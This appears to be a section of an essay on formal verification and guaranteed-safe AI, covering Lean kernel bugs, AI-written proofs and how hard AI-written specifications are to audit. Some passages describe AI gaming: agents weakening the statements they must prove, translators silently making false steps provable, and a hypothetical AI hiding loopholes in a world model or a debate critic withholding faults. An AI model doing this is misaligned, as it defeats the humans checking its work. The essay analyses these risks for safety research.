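Paulson (2026), who has worked on the rival system Isabelle, asks in *Why is it all in the kernel?* whether independent checkers are worthwhile. Paulson knew of no case of one catching an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Isabelle and similar systems use the programming language to stop any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, and they don't need to store the full proof for a second program to check. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

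Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Because the researcher was deliberately looking for faults, this result shows that a second checker helps against an adversary, but not how often it would help in ordinary use.

A false proof can also appear to pass without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reports a bug in Lean's code for cutting up text. The bug made the editor show the blue tick marks of a checked proof beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

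### Can a proof checker prove itself correct?

In October 2026, Lean began to ship with additional kernels, including con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of "False" if that set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the July bug. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for routine use.

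A partial proof that a checker is correct would not have been enough to catch the July bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an earlier checker written in Lean and an unfinished project to verify it. When the bug was found, the verification did not yet cover nested types, and the checker contained the same mistake, copied from the official kernel.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the check is somewhat circular. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. That would take an unlucky coincidence or a deliberate attack, and other kernels can recheck the proof, so the risk seems small.

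Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would offer no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. The proof about con-leche therefore has to assume that the set theory is consistent.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinity. Nobody has proved that such axioms are free of contradictions, but mathematicians rely on them because nobody has found one. For safety, this assumption is among the least worrying parts of the trusted base. In 2026, researchers found several bugs in Lean's programs but no contradiction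 in its axioms.

### Compilers and hardware

Even a correct kernel has to be compiled before it can run, and a compromised compiler can insert malicious code. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes such an attack. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A second alteration makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the changes from the compiler's source code, and they will survive in every later copy even though reading the source would not reveal them.

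Lean's developers reduce this risk with con-ron, a second version of con-leche. They used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way to let a false proof through. The pair is more convincing than two programs written to the same description, because a proof connects the kernels and their compilers have little in common.

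Engineers can also avoid having to trust the compiler by proving properties of the machine code it produces. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. The researchers still have to trust their description of the processor and of Linux.

The processor may not match the description that a proof relies on. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform operations. Most formal descriptions of processors left out timing, so a program could leak secrets despite a correct proof that it was secure.

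The proof must also apply to the system that is actually running. Ammann lists this as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations, such as from a company to a regulator. A developer could prove that one set of network weights is safe and then deploy another, by mistake or on purpose. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two sets would catch a simple substitution, if the regulator can trust the report of what is running.

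### The record of verified software

Verified programs have done well where the proofs apply. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, the verified compiler, had some bugs in its unverified parts, but after about six years of computing time they had found none in its verified optimisation stages. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation stages.

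*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the C code of a small operating-system kernel does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed the assumption about the compiler by connecting the proof to the compiled program.

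*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for faults in such assumptions by examining three systems that each coordinate several computers and have a machine-checked proof. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code that connects each system to its network and disks, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and a fault in one tool could make an incorrect program pass verification.

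For a learned controller, the corresponding parts are the code that prepares the camera image, the link to the brakes and the script that runs the verifier. They are easy to overlook because they seem less interesting than the network, but engineers should test them as thoroughly as if there were no proof.

### What must a reader of an AI-written proof still check?

Mathematics is the clearest case of relying on AI without trusting it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that OpenAI published its own proof, with 440,000 lines, less than four hours later.

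*What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that the conjecture compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. Both formulas take one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply those numbers together, for every possible choice. The *permanent* adds all the products, while the *determinant* adds half of them and subtracts the other half. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$ and the determinant is $ad - bc$. The determinant is quick to compute, but Claude proved that computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size $n$.

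A reader can rely on this result without following the 73,000 lines, but they or somebody they trust have to check the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the kernel.

The formal *statement* has to match the conjecture, because a one-word slip can make it trivial to prove. The conjecture is that, for every power $c$, computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ table takes more than $n^c$ steps once $n is large enough. If the formal version had "for some power $c$" instead, proving it for $c = 1$ would be enough, and any method takes more than $n$ steps because it has to use all $n^2$ entries.

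Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, shows why it is necessary to check that Lean code states the intended theorem. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

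*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately gives a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The altered version asks for two primes whose sum minus the target equals zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 + 3 - 20$ equals zero, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof because the statement as written is true, so adding more kernels cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

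The *definitions* can be wrong even if the statement reads correctly. Claude's theorem covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. In some fields, $1 + 1 = 0$, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. A theorem about the permanent alone would be false there, so the proof has to use a different polynomial. The reader also has to check how "compute" is defined for a polynomial. The polynomials $x$ and $x^2$ are different but agree when $x$ is 0 or 1, so a definition that tested only those values would treat them as the same.

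Definitions can be much longer than the statement that uses them. Xena's example is a formal proof that the company Axiom produced of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement takes a few lines, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

The *axioms* are easier to check, because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. The list would reveal a proof that assumed the conjecture as a new axiom or used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. But the list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. After a Lean update, eight theorems relied on an additional standard axiom, although nobody had changed the files. All 26 files passed six kernels, but 13 statements on the pages had overstated what the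 files proved.

For the *kernel*, the reader should rerun the check instead of relying on a screenshot or the author's word. Lean now has a single command that runs several kernels in an isolated environment. The isolation matters because AI-written code could damage the reader's computer. Large proofs can still be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a computer lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A regulator that depends on the developer's hardware to check the developer's proof is less independent than it may think.

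The reader does not have to check that the Lean proof follows the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the formal version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or rely on its individual steps. But a safety guarantee needs only a faithful formal statement and a valid proof of it, so it can hold even if the AI's explanation of the proof is wrong.

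Having two proofs of VP ≠ VNP provides another way to check that the theorem was stated correctly in Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas and differ at key steps. If the two companies wrote their formal statements separately, somebody could use Lean to prove the statements equivalent, and an error would then go unnoticed only if both statements contained it. AI agents often make the same mistakes, so someone would still need to read the definitions. A reader can compare them with a textbook, because mathematicians agreed on what VP and VNP mean long before any AI wrote them in Lean. A definition of "harm" for a household robot can't be checked this way because no textbook has one.

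## Can people check specifications and models written by AI?

No textbook defines "harm" for a household robot, so somebody has to write a definition, along with a model of the household. In most proposals, AI writes the specification and the world model in a readable language, and experts check both before any proof relies on them. The regress of specifications would then stop at something a person has understood. Ammann writes that as AI scales up the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The plan works only if the experts notice when the specification or the model is wrong.

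### What makes a specification checkable?

Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy specification for people to check. It states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced the formal proof with only occasional high-level instructions from a mathematician. The proof has 13 million lines, but a reader needs to check only one line and a few standard definitions to know what it proves.

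Most useful specifications are longer. The company Succinct used Claude to verify the arguments in a cryptography paper. People spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* notes that a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. That was still much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

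A world model could be even longer. Suppose an AI writes a 5,000-clause model of a hospital ward for a robot that will hand out medicine there, and one clause in 200 is wrong. The model then contains 25 mistakes, and a pharmacist with a 95% chance of catching each one has only a 28% chance of catching them all.

A short specification can still be hard to check. A pharmacist can judge the clause "an adult receives at most 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours", but not the shorter clause "state variable 417 stays below 0.83". Readers can also miss a bad definition when the word is familiar. If the model counts only the tablets that the robot hands out, "receives" leaves out any paracetamol the patient brought from home.

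The pharmacist's job is easier if the clauses are separable, meaning each can be checked without reading the others. If any clause can change the effect of any other, there are about 12.5 million pairs of clauses to consider.

A model is also easier to check if people can test its consequences. The pharmacist could check what the model predicts when a patient has already taken 3 grams and the robot offers 2 more. If the model predicts no overdose, the pharmacist knows it is wrong without having to find the faulty definition.

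Some concepts are hard to check even when the text defining them is short and clear. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface and a fairly clear standard of correctness. He compares a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. A definition of harm seems closer to the seat, because experts could understand every word of an AI's definition and still disagree about whether it is right.

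### How often does AI miss the intended meaning?

Even simple requests can be ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or only the numbers that occur once (1, 3, 4). An AI can formalise either reading and prove a program correct against it. Only the user knows which reading is right, and Lahiri considers this the central bottleneck in turning people's intentions into formal specifications.

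AI systems are much better at writing valid formal language than at capturing what people mean. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds this pattern in translations from ordinary language and warns that verification based on them risks giving false assurance. The first two rows of this table come from recent measurements collected by Tolmach and Klaus (2026) in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification. The third row comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* by Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), who gave three AI systems 161 short programming tasks.

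| What AI wrote | Valid in form | Faithful in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real distributed systems, in the language TLA+ | Nearly 100% | About 46% |
| Graduate-level mathematical statements, in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Specifications of short programs, in Lean | 100% | 75–91% |

The studies measured faithfulness in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the result for real systems is far worse than the result for short programs, and a world model is more like a real system.

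One failure in the TLA+ study would be particularly hard for a reader to notice. The researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A Raft expert would have found it familiar and correct, and only someone who compared it with the code would have seen the problem.

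Another study gave AI translators deliberately false steps to formalise, such as "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One translator, Kimina, copied the step but declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition is never met and the false statement becomes provable. According to Tolmach and Klaus, all the specially trained translators in the study made changes like this without flagging them, and those that were best at translating true statements did so most often.

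These translators had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs does have a reason to weaken the statement it must prove, because an easier statement earns the same reward. The swarm of research agents that exploited a shortcut in a definition shows that agents do find such loopholes.

### How well do readers notice?

The 161 programming tasks come from CLEVER, a benchmark with a human-written Lean specification for each task. To pass, an AI has to write its own specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to the human one. Sosso and colleagues also let the AI systems, which used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, report errors in the human specifications. They ended up with 80 arguably faulty specifications, almost half the total. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings.

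Forty-eight of the 80 contained mistakes in using Lean, and 15 of those had "and" where the author needed "if ... then". For example, "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest element" is a sensible requirement. With "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, which no program can satisfy when given an empty list. Most of the other faults were misreadings of the English description.

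The AI systems did better than the people. Claude wrote a valid specification for 147 of the 161 tasks on its first attempt and for 157 after some guidance. Claude itself judged which specifications were valid, but Sosso and colleagues inspected its work and found its arguments reliable. The benchmark credited only 59 of the 147, mainly because many of the human specifications were faulty. For 13 other tasks, the English allowed a sensible reading that differed from the human author's.

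Half of the specifications in the audit were wrong, even though knowledgeable people had written them and the programs were short. This is a difficulty for any plan that relies on human auditors. But the audit is encouraging in one respect, because people could confirm a particular fault for themselves once an AI had pointed it out and explained it.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. The three systems proved that programs met 34, 33 and 24 of the remaining flawed specifications. Some of those programs may do what the user wanted, but the proofs provide no evidence that they do.

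Expert reviewers can miss faults too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Experts had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required every element found in both lists to appear in the output. An automated check found this fault, two other mislabelled specifications, and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

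Replacing the experts with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. In a study of specifications for the verification tool Verus, language-model judges missed a quarter of the failures. Such a judge can still be useful as an extra check, but anyone who relies on its approval has added a learned component to the trusted base.

### Which aids add something new to trust?

Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool doesn't enlarge the trusted base if people can check for themselves whatever they rely on. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) sets the same condition for formal evidence in general. AI can help produce the evidence, but others must be able to inspect it independently.

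*Generated counterexamples* meet this condition when they reveal a fault. If an AI finds a case in which the ward model would let the robot overdose a patient, the pharmacist can work through the case without trusting the AI. If the AI finds nothing, the model may still have a fault, and approving it on that basis adds the AI to the trusted base. A solver that proves that no counterexample exists can supply a certificate, but only for a property that somebody has already written down.

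*Tests drawn from a specification* can measure how much it rules out. Lahiri describes a method that starts from examples with known answers and alters the answers. A good specification accepts the originals and rejects the altered versions. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. Here is how the experts' "strong" specification and the corrected one would treat it and four altered outputs:

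| Output | "Strong" specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |

The faulty specification catches only half of the altered outputs. A computer can run this test before anyone has written the program. No learned component enters the trusted base if people supply the examples, but if an AI supplies them, a person has to approve each answer. The result also depends on which alterations are chosen, because a specification can reject every mistake on the list and still accept one that nobody thought to include. Other researchers who tested CLEVER's specifications automatically flagged only 18 tasks as defective, compared with the 80 that Sosso and colleagues found.

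A person's time is better spent checking *cases where two candidate specifications differ*. TiCoder uses a language model to generate several versions of a program, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards every version that keeps duplicates. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining versions, ten answers would be enough to choose among a thousand.

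In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the large effect suggests that people are much better at judging a concrete case than at reading code.

TiCoder's questions depend on a language model, though, and if every version contains the same mistake, TiCoder never asks about it. Language models often make the same mistakes. Sosso and colleagues found that asking for more readings helped less than they had hoped. They had Claude list up to four readings of each task on which its guided attempt had failed to match the human specification. Of the 24 such tasks where the human specification was sound, Claude proved one of its readings equivalent to it in only nine. An auditor can trust their own answers without trusting the model, but can't assume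 that the model asked about everything important.

*Translation back into ordinary language* lets people who can't read Lean take part, but it is also the aid most likely to add a learned component without anyone noticing. If an AI translated Kimina's statement as "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$", the reader would see the original sentence and approve it, because the translation left out the faulty words "natural number". Succinct had Claude build a document with the Lean code beside the English statements, which made the review much easier and avoided relying on the English alone. Ordinary software could also translate by fixed rules. Its English would be clumsy, but it would always include "for every natural number $x$".

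To check a model of software, engineers can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this because it catches some translation mistakes with little effort, and it needs no learned component. It works less well for a model of a hospital ward, because engineers can compare the model with past records but can't give patients overdoses to test its predictions of harm.

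A proof that two separately written specifications are equivalent, like the one suggested for VP ≠ VNP, seems to offer a stronger comparison. But the form of the proof matters. CLEVER's version was roughly

$$\text{for every program } f:\quad f \text{ always satisfies } P \iff f \text{ always satisfies } Q.$$

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every $f$, and the equivalence holds trivially. A single impossible case, such as the empty list in the earlier example, makes a specification unsatisfiable. Claude proved two such trivial equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one, just as one could require a picture that the stop-sign detector accepts.

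### Could AI systems debate a specification?

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. One system would defend the ward model and the other would attack it. The critic might claim that clause 3,112 lets the robot ignore medicine from home. The defender might reply that clause 40 covers this, and the pharmacist would then need to read only those two clauses and the definitions they use.

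The CLEVER audit was like a debate without a defender, since AI systems made the accusations and the benchmark's authors judged them. Its success suggests that people can settle such disputes when the programs are short. A defender would matter more for a large model, where an accusation may look convincing only because the judge hasn't seen another clause that answers it.

Debate doesn't require the judge to trust either system by itself, but it works only if the critic finds any serious fault in the model and can explain it, and the defender can't talk the judge out of a valid objection. Both systems might miss the fault because they were trained on similar data, or the critic might deliberately not report it. Debate therefore adds learned components to the trusted base whenever people treat the critic's failure to win as evidence that a specification is safe.

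### Can people keep up with the writing?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects AI to speed up world modelling a great deal but opposes automating it fully. An AI that built the whole model could make mistakes or deliberately deceive its users in the one part the verifier doesn't check. The post instead proposes training narrow AI systems as experts in a modelling language to assist the human experts who write the models. Ideally, people could audit every part of the result.

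The speed of AI makes this condition harder to meet. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. A pharmacist who reads 200 clauses a day needs 25 working days to read the ward model, and an AI might revise it many times before the pharmacist finishes. If the pharmacist starts approving changes without reading them, world modelling has become fully automated, even though a person still signs off on every version.

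The large amount of proof that AI now writes is not itself the problem, because a proof checker can check it without a person reading it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a person reading one line a second without sleeping would need nearly six years to finish them.

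The specifications for that project were much easier to check. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic process derived them from the libraries' existing tests. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program under test fail. An auditor can learn what that property means once and apply it to every library, whereas the clauses about patients, medicines and nurses in a ward model have no such common pattern.

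*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used a fleet of AI agents to build and verify a whole computing stack, from the application down to a chip design, in five weeks. Its author, an expert in formal methods, doesn't claim that other researchers could do the same. The project shows that AI can do much of the work of proof, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary auditors could understand everything such a fleet produces.

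Stronger, shorter requirements can give experts less to read. Lahiri observes that a single well-chosen invariant, a condition that must hold throughout a program module, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. On the ward, a rule about the total amount of each medicine in a patient's body might replace hundreds of rules about particular prescriptions. Experts would still need to examine that rule and its definition of "total amount" very carefully.

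Auditors could also read only the clauses that a proof uses. Suppose the ward model begins by allowing everything, and each clause rules something out. If a safety proof uses only 40 of the 5,000 clauses, it remains valid even if all the others are false, because removing a clause only allows more behaviour. With the same error rates as before, the chance that at least one wrong clause gets past the pharmacist falls from 72% to about 1%. Software can track which clauses a proof uses, much as Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem. Auditors save less reading if the robot needs many proofs that use different clauses, and the method doesn't carry over directly to models that assign probabilities.

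Independent reviewers are also scarce. Keles points out that people trust seL4 and CompCert partly because other researchers reviewed them closely, built on them, and found bugs in the process. Keles estimates that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and most of it will never receive that much attention. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers state which properties they proved and what they assumed. Reviewers would then at least know which properties and assumptions to check.

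The infrastructure that AI runs on may be easier to audit than a hospital ward, since many security properties of software have short definitions. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents for public discussion a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure.

All the error rates in this section also come from AI systems that were, as far as anyone knows, trying to write correct specifications. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticises the common assumption that AI output must be good because it is formal. An AI that wanted to leave a loophole in the ward model would put it where the pharmacist was least likely to look, so a 95% detection rate for honest mistakes would be a poor guide to the chance of catching it.

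The proposal to use narrow AI systems is partly a response to this danger, since a system trained only to write models may be less able to plan a deception. But ARIA's programme now relies on general frontier models instead of training its own. The most helpful assistants may also be the most dangerous if misaligned. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that an assistant could choose counterexamples by predicting what will surprise the human expert. An assistant that can do this can also predict which faults the expert is unlikely to notice.

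## Do guarantees solve the problem or only move it?

A world model can pass every audit and still leave out something that matters. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) therefore argues that developers who have a proof still face the hard part, which is convincing people that the model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its advocates often claim too much, and would rather they did *threat modelling* directly, which means listing the dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't occur.

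Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) argues that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. The alternatives do rely on such assumptions. Testers assume that their tests resemble real use, and people who model threats assume that their list of threats is complete. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, so the strength of the reply depends on what people can do with an assumption once it is explicit.

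### When does it help to write an assumption down?

David Manheim's post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* responds to the critics with a narrow example, published formal rules for self-driving cars. One rule requires a car to drive so that it will stay at least 50 centimetres away from pedestrians, even if it accelerates for a short reaction time before braking.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres a second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops 2.7 seconds after the start, having travelled about 17 metres. In that time, a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres a second covers 4 metres, and a child who runs at 5 metres a second covers 13.5. If the proof assumes that pedestrians walk, the car need not slow down for a child standing 10 metres to the side of its path, even though the child could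 be in front of it two seconds later.

This example shows how the rules might permit reckless driving if their assumptions about pedestrians were wrong, as one critic of the post objected. It also shows what Ammann's reply gets right, since the walking speed is a number that a parent or a regulator can find, dispute and change. A driving network trained on quiet streets might make the same assumption, but nobody would know where in the network to look for it.

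Other assumptions are harder to do anything with:

| Assumption | Can people check it beforehand? | Can the car notice when it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared | Yes, on a test track | Yes, whenever it brakes |
| Nobody near the road moves faster than 1.5 metres a second | Yes, and it is false | Sometimes, but perhaps too late |
| The detector misses at most one stop sign in a thousand | Only for conditions like those in the tests | Rarely, unless a map also records the sign |
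| The world model includes every way the car can do harm | No | No |

Stating the last two assumptions can do harm, because a certificate that lists them beside the braking figure makes all four look equally solid. The last row is also hardly an assumption about the car, since it restates the hope that the whole exercise has succeeded.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but where it moves matters a great deal. Proving that a car stops in time moves part of the problem to the brakes, which engineers can measure, while proving that it obeys a stop-sign detector moves the problem to another neural network, which is about as hard to check as the one driving the car. Threat modelling is also less of a rival to proof than Hatfield-Dodds suggests. Somebody has to list the dangers before anyone can decide what the world model should include, and a proof can then rule out some of them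 more thoroughly than an argument in prose.

Runtime monitors are useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee has the form "if the brakes work this well, the car stops in time", and a monitor can check the brakes. Hatfield-Dodds has also objected that monitors would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The objection is mistaken, but it shows how easily the word "guarantee" misleads. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" instead, and Manheim then added "modulo assumptions" to the post's title.

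### The Mars lander and the DNA synthesiser

Andrew Dickson, the other main critic whom Ammann answers, argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

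Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it would not have guaranteed any mission's success.

Omohundro replies that engineers already handle the physical world well without proving everything from first principles. Bridge designers have equations, tables of material strengths and known limits within which both apply, and their bridges rarely fall down. An AI could design a bridge and supply a machine-checked proof that the design follows those rules, so people would no longer have to trust the designer's word.

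The rules work partly because bridge designers want their bridges to stand, which weakens this reply. A designer who wanted a collapse could search for a bridge that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants much more detailed models for that reason. Until those exist, a proof that an untrusted AI followed the rules gives less assurance than the same proof about an honest engineer.

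Omohundro also argues that physics already supplies a complete foundation for such models, because the known laws predict every experiment at everyday energies. Critics answered that even if those laws determine exactly how water freezes, for example, nobody can work out the details from them without measurements of real water. This matters for the highest levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where a proof has to connect the world model to the laws of physics. In practice, that connection usually depends on experiments, which can miss things.

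The dispute about DNA synthesis shows more clearly how a claim can change under criticism. Tegmark and Omohundro had described a world in which synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson similarly points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage.

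Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign each one cryptographically. The machine would check the signature on every order and refuse anything unsigned. The proof would then concern only the machine's electronics and software, not biology.

This is a good proposal, and better than a list of banned sequences because it also stops pathogens that nobody has thought of. But it answers Dickson by giving up the claim that Dickson attacked, which is that the proof shows a sequence is harmless. The proof now shows only that the board approved the sequence. The board still has to judge whether it is harmless, but can at least take its time, ask for experiments and refuse when in doubt. Researchers would have to wait for approval of each new sequence.

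Ammann defends a more ambitious version, in which researchers would check every viral protein against the surface of human cells and develop an antibody against each one that could let a virus in. Synthesisers would not make fragments for which no antibody is possible. Ammann accepts that this is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only part of the danger, because a synthesiser could still make the gene for a toxin unrelated to any virus.

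### What remains after the claim is narrowed?

Ammann defends guaranteed-safe AI but concedes that its scope is limited. Ammann recommends it for domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

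Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The reply does not answer this criticism, because the systems that caused the alarm talk to people, write code and act on the open internet, and a verified controller for an electricity grid does not make them safe.

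Ammann answers that a single workflow could produce many narrow applications, which together would cover a lot of useful work, and that guarantees could protect the infrastructure a dangerous AI would attack. The second answer has become more convincing since 2025 because AI now writes proofs about software on a large scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, takes the same modest position that verification can't eliminate every risk but can secure many vulnerable components. One of its examples is a proof that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems. Such a proof limits where the agent can act, whatever its intentions, but doesn't show that it will act well within those systems.

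Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and so far this looks right. AI has proved famous conjectures but still often gets formal models of real systems wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them "challenging to construct".

The same document illustrates the limits of replacing neural networks with hand-written programs. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't write down how to recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will fail to match machine learning on tasks like recognising a person, so some risk will always remain that verified software doesn't address.

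Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects to learned components even in the guardrail. Worden compares a neural network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, people know those 120 answers are right but have no theory for inferring whether the rest are. Worden therefore wants the world model to be symbolic AI or conventional software, which people can reason about.

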